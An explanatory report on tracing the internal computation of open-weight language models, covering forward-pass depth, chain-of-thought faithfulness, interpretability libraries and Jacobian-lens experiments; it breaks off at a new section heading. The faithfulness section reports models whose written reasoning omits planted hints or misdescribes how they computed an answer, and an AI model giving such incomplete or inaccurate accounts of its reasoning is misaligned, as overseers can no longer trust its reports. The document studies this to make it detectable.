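# Tracing the internal computation of open-weight language models as they reason

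## How a language model reasons within one forward pass and across many

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It produces essays, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems by repeating this operation, adding a chosen piece to the text each time. To get from the text to the probabilities, the program computes millions of intermediate numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to the output.

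Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Sometimes this text is close to a record of how the model reached its answer. In other cases the model computes the answer without writing the steps down, or the text leaves out something that decided the outcome. Readers usually cannot tell from the text alone which of these happened.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. For example, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a test network, built at Google DeepMind, with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 28 layers.

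The vectors pass through the layers in order. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token position instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In the notation of a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with hₗ for the residual stream after layer l, each layer performs two additions:

hₗ′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

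hₗ = hₗ′ + MLPₗ(hₗ′)

The stream at any layer therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Most tools for tracing a model's computation rely on this additive structure, because it lets a researcher ask how much one component contributed, or remove that contribution and see what changes.

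Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head scores how well the query at one position matches the keys at that and earlier positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to widen it, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to its original width. MLPs often retrieve facts. Newer designs alter the details. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs.

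After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities, and the program uses them to pick a token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation.

### Depth and length

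Completing the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If a model produces "Austin" immediately, any use of Texas has to happen within the layers of a single forward pass. The model can also write that Dallas is in Texas first, then read "Texas" back as input when it produces the capital. This spreads the steps over more forward passes by generating more text.

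The intermediate steps a model writes out are called a chain of thought. In 2022, researchers showed that prompting models to reason step by step improved their answers. Developers later began training models, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, is an early example with public weights.

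A language model can reason through an intermediate step within one forward pass, without writing that step out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied the Dallas prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found an internal Texas step alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the same prompt in the open-weight model Gemma-2 2B.

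When a model answers a multi-step question, the intermediate results do not always become readable in earlier layers than the final answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports roughly that order. The intermediate entity was already prominent by layer 5, at an earlier position in the prompt, and the probability of the final answer rose in the layers after it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found the opposite order in the open-weight model GPT-J. At the last token of three-step questions, a decoding tool could recover the final answer from around layer 5 on average, but the two intermediate entities only from around layers 10 and 11. The order in which a tool can decode results is therefore not a reliable guide to the order in which the model computes them.

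Depth also has a hard limit because information in a transformer can move up to the next layer or across to a later position, but never from a late layer back to an early one. A late result can return to the first layer only if the model chooses a token and that token is fed back in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a measure based on this limit called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that does not pass through an interpretable point such as a written token. Wide layers add little to this depth because summing n numbers in pairs takes only about log₂ n successive steps. The researchers calculated upper bounds for the open-weight Gemma 3 family of 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest, at the longest text each accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations in the smallest model.

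*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applied a refined version of the measure across open-weight models. The measured depth closely tracked the number of layers and had grown slowly over recent years. Developers have instead extended computation by having models write more. Kimi K3 is an exception, with unusually high depth per layer because it uses a different kind of attention layer, and so are "looped" models, which run the same layers several times. Latent-reasoning models go further by feeding vectors back in place of tokens, so their opaque serial depth grows with every step.

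In practice, models do far less in one pass than these bounds allow. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on a graph in which several branches of equal length run outward from a starting node. The prompt names the node at the end of one branch, and the model must immediately name the first node on that branch. Nothing near the start distinguishes the branches, so scoring above chance requires following connections over several steps. A tiny transformer trained from scratch reached three steps, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, reached seven. Success meant only beating chance by a statistically detectable margin. When the researchers trained models to write out the path, the models learned to follow twenty steps in only 20 training updates. The limit seems to come mostly from what models learn when training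 rewards only the final answer, since in earlier work small transformers trained on short and long problems together handled at least 15 steps in one pass.

Recall of facts shows a similar pattern. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium), and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. On four-step questions, every model tested was at or near chance. Part of the difficulty is retrieving the facts rather than chaining them. When the prompt included lookup tables for each step, and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all of the two- and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The ability also appears late in training.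 In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on a very simple two-step question about birth years.

One of Greenblatt's results complicates the division between depth and length. Gemini 3 Pro's scores come from prompts with filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without the filler, the model scored 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no intermediate results, but they give the layers more positions to work on in parallel. Extra text can therefore help a model even when the text's content contributes nothing.

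### Why the written reasoning may not report the computation

The limited depth of a forward pass suggests that a model needs written reasoning to solve hard enough problems. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues from a set of theorems that no training method can compress the reasoning for an inherently serial task into a few tokens. Even when the model needs the written reasoning, the text may not describe the computation accurately.

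*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap with an analogy. A person stands in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Their memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. Only the board carries information forward, but the person doesn't have to write down every calculation and may use a private shorthand. The board stands for the model's tokens. Transformers also cache keys and values from earlier positions, but the cache only saves time, because rerunning the model on the same tokens would reproduce it exactly. This matters for tracing because every later forward pass can use an activation that encodes "Texas" at the position of "Dallas", even if the model never writes "Texas".

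*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to count as a faithful explanation. Its steps must causally affect the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. The paper also collects cases that fail these conditions. When experimenters planted an answer in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint only about 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 25%. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits, but its internal computation also used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. Some researchers caution that hint tests overstate the problem, and a text that omits one influence may still be accurate about the rest.

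There is also evidence that a model can make a decision before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode a model's choice to call a tool from its activations before the written reasoning began.

These findings are compatible with the depth argument. When a problem is too long for one forward pass, the model has to use tokens to store intermediate results, and its training on human text gives some reason to expect those tokens to have their ordinary meaning. When a problem is short enough to solve without writing out intermediate results, the text doesn't have to reflect the computation. Most of the clearest failures come from these short problems.

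### What open weights allow

Checking the text a model writes against its internal computation requires access to that computation. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run, and open source as also including the training data and code. Notable open-weight releases range from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. Claude and GPT models, by contrast, are available only through their developers' interfaces.

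A closed interface takes in text and returns text, sometimes with a few token probabilities. With the weights, a researcher can save the activation at any layer and position, overwrite it in the middle of a run and let the run continue. The researcher can also calculate how a small change in any internal number would change the output. Open weights also make it easier to check whether a model reasoned before answering, because anyone running the model can see every token it generates. Greenblatt could not switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so the experiment relied on starting the model's reply for it and rejecting any response that came back with reasoning. That left a small chance that the model had reasoned without the interface showing it.

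Checking whether a model has simply memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin requires its training data as well as its weights, and that data is available only for fully open models such as Olmo 3.

### Three claims of rising strength

Statements about what happens inside a model vary widely in how much they assert, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

**A state is decodable** if an outside tool can recover information from the activations, such as "Texas" from a middle layer during the Dallas prompt. The evidence is accurate recovery on examples that weren't used to build the tool. A trained classifier should also be more accurate than one that sees only the text. Otherwise, the classifier itself may have learned that Dallas is in Texas. Information can be decodable even if no later layer uses it.

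Showing that a model causally uses a state requires an intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". The specific answer makes the result convincing, because if the model had only become less confident in "Austin", the researchers might simply have damaged something. Even a clean result like this shows only that one pathway matters, and others may contribute too. In the Dallas case, the model also used a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Claiming that a model "worked out" an answer through a given step requires this kind of causal evidence. Claiming that it "had already decided" requires it too, along with evidence that the decision was in place before the reasoning appeared.

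A model deliberates in the full sense only when it compares alternatives and the comparison determines the outcome. This is hard to identify from behavior alone. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have considered both paths, used a cached response or followed a local rule, and an observer would see the same turn in each case. To establish deliberation, a researcher would need to find at least two alternatives represented before the outcome was settled, and an internal state that tracks the model's assessment of each. Changing only the assessment of one alternative should then shift the choice in the predicted direction.

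Comparing alternatives counts as reasoning only if the scores depend on an assessment of the alternatives themselves, such as where each path leads. Scoring the whole vocabulary isn't enough, because the unembedding does that in every forward pass. The highest-scoring tokens tend to be chosen even when the model is reproducing a memorised phrase.

Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch to pick the right branch out of five in a graph. Its attention concentrated on the path running back from the target to the start, which suggests that it traced this one route in reverse and never assessed the other four branches. A model may therefore choose correctly without weighing the options. Attention patterns are only correlational evidence, however, so confirming this explanation would require an intervention.

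## The public tools and the models they cover

Researchers need software that can access a model's intermediate states while it runs, either to read them or to change them and see what happens. Such software now works on most open-weight models. Several tracing methods also need a component built for the specific model being studied, and few of these components exist for the largest models.

### Recording and changing activations

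Most researchers run open-weight models in PyTorch, a programming library that builds a network out of nested modules, such as an attention layer or an MLP. The user can attach a hook to any module. A hook is a function that runs each time the module produces an output. It can save that output, called an activation, or replace it with a different vector, in which case every later layer computes from the replacement.

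Patching involves both saving and overwriting activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know which activations a model relies on when it completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". They run the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and save the activation at "Oakland" in a middle layer. They then run the Dallas prompt with a hook that overwrites the activation at "Dallas" with the saved one. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the model was using that activation. Because the swap changes both the city and the state, it can't show whether the model used the activation's information about the city or about the state.

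A researcher can generate a long chain of thought with a fast engine and record its activations afterwards with a slower one. This works because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so running the finished text through the model in a single forward pass yields the same activations as the original generation, apart from small rounding differences. For interventions, however, the hook has to stay in place while the model generates, because a changed activation may change the next token and with it all the text that follows.

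Long chains of thought produce a lot of data. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers, and its residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, saving the stream after every layer takes

61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes

or about 0.87 MB per token. A 10,000-token trace comes to about 8.7 GB. Saving the outputs of the attention and MLP parts as well would triple that. A single layer, on the other hand, needs only 14 KB per token, or 143 MB for the whole trace, so it helps to know in advance which layers matter.

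The weights are a bigger obstacle than the activations. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A server with eight 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) has only 640 GB of GPU memory.

One solution is to run the experiment on someone else's machines. *NNsight and NDIF* describes two tools for this, an open-source library called nnsight and a remote service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch operations, which nnsight collects into a graph instead of executing immediately. NDIF then runs the graph on a model already loaded in memory and sends back the results. The graph can include calculations such as applying a probe, so the researcher may only need to download one score per token instead of 8.7 GB of activations.

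According to NDIF's *NNsight* page, anyone can register for a free key, and the hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's model list marks the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as "warm" and smaller Llama models as "hot". This suggests that the largest models have to load before an experiment can start.

### The general libraries

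TransformerLens is a widely used library for tracing a model's computation on a researcher's own hardware. One command runs a model and returns its output and a cache of its activations. Earlier versions reimplemented every supported model. This made interpretability code portable, but new models took a long time to add, and any difference between the copy and the original could introduce errors. Larson (2026) announced a redesign in *TransformerLens 3.0* that keeps the original model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, and adds a uniform set of hooks to it. The April 2026 release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

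The redesign also changed what the library records by default. Older versions adjusted a model's weights on loading, for example by folding normalisation constants into neighbouring matrices. These adjustments preserve the model's predictions but change some of its activations. Version 3.0 leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the old processing. A probe trained on activations from an older version may therefore give wrong readings on activations from the new one.

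TransformerLens 3.0 was less convenient for very large models. At release, its new loading system did not support the old options for spreading a model over several devices. Larson listed that and quantised loading (storing weights at lower precision) as work for the following three months. NDIF had already reworked nnsight's support for vLLM, a fast engine for serving language models, in December 2025 so that it could split each layer across several GPUs.

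The newest general tool, interp-engine, also builds on vLLM. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the August 2026 release, which lets users read or overwrite values at 34 standard points in architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. In Lin's benchmarks, it had over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model of about 280 billion parameters. A companion tool works out which GPUs an experiment needs. Lin also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models and found several cases where the other engines were wrong. Software errors like these can easily be mistaken for facts about a model, so it is worth checking a result in a second library.

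interp-engine came out of Neuronpedia, an open-source website where people can explore and steer models without installing anything. An organisation called Decode Research runs it. Visitors can generate attribution graphs, apply lenses, browse features and read translations of activations into sentences. The archive of Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, shows how quickly the collection has grown: in June 2026 it added a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models, and in October an improved Jacobian lens.

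Hosted tools have usage limits that slow work on long reasoning traces. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, set a default limit of 120 explanation requests per hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, translating every token of a 10,000-token trace would take more than five hours.

### Components built for particular models

A lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words, needs matrices fitted separately for each model. Attribution graphs need transcoders, which replace a model's MLP layers and approximate their calculations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is related, but instead describes the activation at one location by breaking it into a small number of active features and reconstructing it from them.

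*circuit-tracer* is the main public library for attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* introduced it in May 2025 with examples on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Coverage grew as people trained more transcoders. In August 2025, Lin (*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*) announced support for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, and added the reasoning model Qwen3-4B to Neuronpedia. Prompts for that model could be at most 64 tokens long, far shorter than a typical chain of thought. Neuronpedia reported that a January 2026 update connected the library to nnsight, so it could in principle handle any model for which someone supplies transcoders.

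The *circuit-tracer* package had reached version 0.5.0 by May 2026. Its documentation (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but describes the nnsight connection, which Gemma 3 requires, as still experimental and more memory-intensive. Standard graphs also don't explain attention patterns. An extension by OpenMOSS adds features for attention, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) made this extension available for Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

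Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with separate versions for the base and chat models. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, some of which are mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. Researchers can use it to find and steer features, but it has no transcoders, so they can't use it to build the kind of graph that *circuit-tracer* produces. According to Alibaba Cloud, the release contains 14 sets of SAEs for seven models, trained on half a billion tokens.

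Jacobian lenses have spread faster than any of these. Anthropic published the method and its code in July 2026, and within days Neuronpedia's *Welcome to the J-Space* (2026) offered fitted lenses for 36 models. Others soon published their own, such as *jspace lenses*, which covers five models, including Gemma 4. The largest model with a public lens is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in the collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

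Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) translate an activation into a few sentences of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them on Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) and released trained versions for open-weight models. kitft hosts these versions on Hugging Face (*NLA Models*). Each one reads only one layer of its model.

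The table lists the main releases. Where the makers give no hardware requirement, the last column lists a covered model and the memory its weights occupy, usually calculated at two bytes per parameter, but actual use needs more memory.

| Release | Maker | Date | Models covered | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *circuit-tracer*, per-layer transcoders | Anthropic Fellows and outside contributors | May 2025; version 0.5.0 by May 2026 | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, Gemma 3 270M to 27B | A 15 GB GPU for Gemma 2 2B; 54 GB for Gemma 3 27B |
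| *circuit-tracer*, cross-layer transcoders | As above | From August 2025 | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B | 40 GB for GPT-OSS 20B, less in compressed form |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 270M to 27B; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B only | 54 GB for the 27B model |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Alibaba's Qwen team | By May 2026 | SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including Qwen3.5 27B | 54 GB for Qwen3.5 27B; more for the mixture-of-experts models |
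| Jacobian lenses | Neuronpedia | July 2026 | 36 models, up to Llama 70B | 140 GB for Llama 70B |
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | A Hugging Face contributor | 2026 | Eight models, from Qwen3.5 4B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 140 to 280 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its reduced precision |
| Natural language autoencoders | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | May 2026 | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | For the part that writes the description, 54 GB for Gemma 3 27B and about 140 GB for Llama 3.3 70B; training the Gemma 3 27B version took 16 H100 GPUs |

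### Where coverage stops

Probes, steering and patching can be used on the largest open-weight models, because they need only access to activations and enough computing power to run the model. Jacobian lenses reach at least 280 billion parameters. The released NLAs go up to 70 billion. The transcoder sets in *circuit-tracer* and Gemma Scope 2 go up to 27 billion, and the cross-layer ones to 20 billion. SAEs are available for larger models than transcoders are. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers a 70-billion-parameter model. None of these releases covers Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

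Most of this gap comes from how much someone has to build before a method works. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream 5,376 numbers wide. A linear probe on one layer needs one weight for each of those numbers plus a constant, or 5,377 values. A laptop can train it once the activations and their labels exist.

A Jacobian lens needs a square matrix of 5,376² (about 29 million) values for each layer. That is over 5,000 times as many as a probe, but the fitting procedure calculates them from the model's gradients, averaged over a set of prompts, and does not have to discover a large vocabulary of features. *Jacobian Lens Playground* recommends about 100 prompts for a first lens and notes that the released ones use 1,000. The lens for DeepSeek-V4-Flash used only 25. It shows that the method can run on a model of that size, but the small sample is a reason to check its readings more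 carefully than those of lenses fitted on more prompts.

Transcoders are much larger. The wide version for Gemma 3 has about 262,000 features per layer, and each feature needs two vectors of 5,376 values, one to detect it and one to write its effect. That makes 2 × 262,144 × 5,376, or about 2.8 billion values per layer, and roughly 175 billion for all 62 layers, which is more than six times the size of the model itself. A narrower version with about 16,000 features per layer has around 11 billion values in total but gives a coarser description.

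Training these features also takes far more data than fitting a lens. Qwen-Scope used half a billion tokens, which is little by the standards of language model training, but saving every layer of DeepSeek-R1's residual stream for that many tokens would take about 437 terabytes. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total to produce Gemma Scope 2.

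Cross-layer transcoders also need more parameters and computation, because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. The number of layer pairs grows roughly with the square of the depth, from 351 in the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B to 1,953 in the 62-layer 27B model. McDougall and colleagues reduced the extra computation with specialised code, but still had to spread the parameters across many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models.

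NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. Each one consists of two language models: a full-sized copy of the original, which writes the description, and a shortened copy, which tries to reconstruct the activation from it. For layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, the two have about 46 billion parameters in total. The main stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Using an NLA is also slow, because it writes around 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the NLA would have to generate about five million tokens of explanation.

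A developer that can afford to train a model of several hundred billion parameters could probably afford to train transcoders for it too. Researchers can already probe, steer and patch the full DeepSeek-R1, but until someone publishes transcoders for it, they have to use a much smaller model to get an attribution graph. Applying conclusions from the smaller model to the full DeepSeek-R1 is extrapolation, so those conclusions need to be tested separately on the larger model.

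## Reading a layer as words: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and is usually the easiest way to get a first look at what a middle layer contains. The three lenses in common use all end by applying the model's own unembedding, but they differ in what they do to the activation first.

### Three routes to the vocabulary

The logit lens applies the unembedding directly. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. With hₗ for the residual stream after layer l and U for the unembedding matrix, its reading is

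softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because layers only add to the residual stream, this is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens is a reasonable approximation near the end of the network and a poor one earlier, because later layers also change which directions stand for which concepts. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face tutorial, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens returns fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

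The tuned lens, which dates from 2023, tries to correct for this with a fitted map:

softmax(U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the constant vector bₗ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output, averaged over a large amount of text. The tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, but it is worse at finding intermediate states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a prompt with Mars as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens showed Mars before red, but only in the upper layers.

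The tuned lens skips ahead because its training rewards anything that helps predict the output, including correlations with computation that later layers have yet to do. Suppose a number x in the activation adds px to a word's final score, and later layers add qy, where y comes from elsewhere in the prompt. If y tends to be about r times x in the training text, the best-fitting map from x to the score has a slope of p + qr, which includes y's contribution as if it came from x. The effect was more extreme in the earliest layers of Sonnet 4.5, where the fitted matrix did almost nothing and the lens's advantage came from bₗ, which is the same for every input.

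The derivative of the score with respect to x, on the other hand, is just p. Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from derivatives of this kind. Let z(t′) be the final-layer state at position t′. The lens uses the matrix

Jₗ = average of ∂z(t′)/∂hₗ(t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

and its reading is

softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry gives how fast one number in the final state changes as one number in the current activation changes. The logit lens is the special case where Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged.

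Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context. Strengthening "spider" raises the score of "eight" when the question is about legs, but not in most other texts that mention spiders. Averaged over many prompts, strengthening "spider" mainly makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point.

The average also covers later positions, because models often retrieve facts before they need them. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains this in a response invited by Anthropic and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next word will tend to miss it. Versions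 of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered those concepts more reliably than the other two lenses. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and large for translation and arithmetic. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, as expected of a tool that shows a step before the answer. On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens in *J-Space* found "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything relevant.

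### Arithmetic within a single forward pass

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model correctly completes with 49. Done one operation at a time, the calculation gives 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers tracked each number's J-lens rank at the last token across the model's depth, scaled from 0 to 100.

None of the three numbers ranks highly in the first third of the network. Their ranks then rise together until a depth of about 71, where 21 reaches first place. The number 42 reaches first place roughly eight points later, and 49 does so only in the final layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the output.

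The order of lens readings would be weak evidence by itself, since *Layer-Order Inversion* found final answers that became decodable before the steps leading to them. But Gurnee and colleagues also replaced activations at different depths, and the depths at which each value affected the answer matched the lens readings. Nanda points out that directions calculated from average differences between activations, without any lens, also worked in the same bands of layers. He adds that the boundaries may be less sharp than they look, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers. Still, for this model and this kind of sum, there is good evidence that the model worked out the answer through 21 and 42.

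A model can do such calculations while it writes about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. The copy was accurate and showed no sign of the calculation. But halfway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively deeper layers, then switched to the end of the word being copied. The target concept almost never appeared in the readings when the model wasn't told to think about it.

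### Swapping spider for ant

The J-lens also gives researchers something to intervene on. Each row of the matrix U·Jₗ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token, called its J-lens vector. To exchange one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues take the vectors vₛ and vₜ for the source and target words and work out how much of each the activation h contains. The two vectors aren't at right angles, so this takes a small calculation (a pseudoinverse) to avoid counting their overlap twice. If the amounts are cₛ and cₜ, exchanging them gives

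h′ = h + (cₛ − cₜ)(vₜ − vₛ)

If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 0.3 of "ant", for example, the intervention adds 4.7 times the "ant" vector and subtracts 4.7 times the "spider" vector. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

The researchers applied this swap at every token position of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. As in the Texas and California experiment, such a specific new answer is hard to explain by damage alone.

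Similar swaps changed other kinds of behavior:

- **A planned rhyme.** After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The earlier word changed too, so the model was already using the planned rhyme when it chose that word.
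- **An English intermediate in a Chinese task.** Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", and the lens showed the English "big" in the middle layers. Swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".
- **A choice between two options.** The model saw a history of choices between A and B, along with a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the answer, and exchanging them reversed the choice.

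In the last of these experiments, the prompt named both strategies, but only the one that fitted the outcome appeared strongly in the readings. This shows that the model used a selected strategy to choose a letter, but not whether it had compared the two first.

The researchers tested the swap systematically on 50 two-step factual prompts, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only when the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the failed cases, the J-lens vector may have been a poor match for the direction the model uses, so the failures don't show that the model reached those answers some other way.

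#### Could the swap have carried the answer?

Another possible explanation for these successes is that the vector for "spider" already contains a little of "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". The swap would then insert the answer directly, so its success would not be evidence of an intermediate step. Nanda describes a more general version for countries and capitals. A model might represent Paris as roughly "France" plus "capital city", and combine the two without looking up France's capital as a separate step.

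Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the intermediates works only because the swap carries a hidden piece of the answer. They compared this swap with one that exchanged the answers, applying both at different depths. If the hidden piece were responsible, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network (the median across successful trials in Sonnet 4.5). The model was therefore using the intermediate before the answer direction had any influence, so a hidden piece of the answer is unlikely to explain the effect.

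#### J-space and the remainder

The J-lens has one vector for every token in the vocabulary, far more than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Enough of these vectors together can reconstruct any activation, so a full reconstruction would reveal very little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, typically up to 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that such combinations can produce. An activation's J-space component is the part that the best such combination captures, and the remainder is everything else.

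The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would explain. To measure its share of the causal effect, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space component typically made up 10–15% of the resulting direction.

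They then repeated the swap on 90 two-step prompts. Exchanging only the J-space components changed the answer as intended on 61% of trials, about the same as the original J-lens swap (60%). Exchanging the much larger remainders changed it as intended on 28%. Some of those successes could have come from later layers reading the concept in the remainder and writing it back into J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%.

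In these Claude models, a small, readable part of the activation carries most of the effect of an intermediate result that the model doesn't write out. This finding covers factual questions that take a few steps, and other computations behave differently.

### When the reading and the computation come apart

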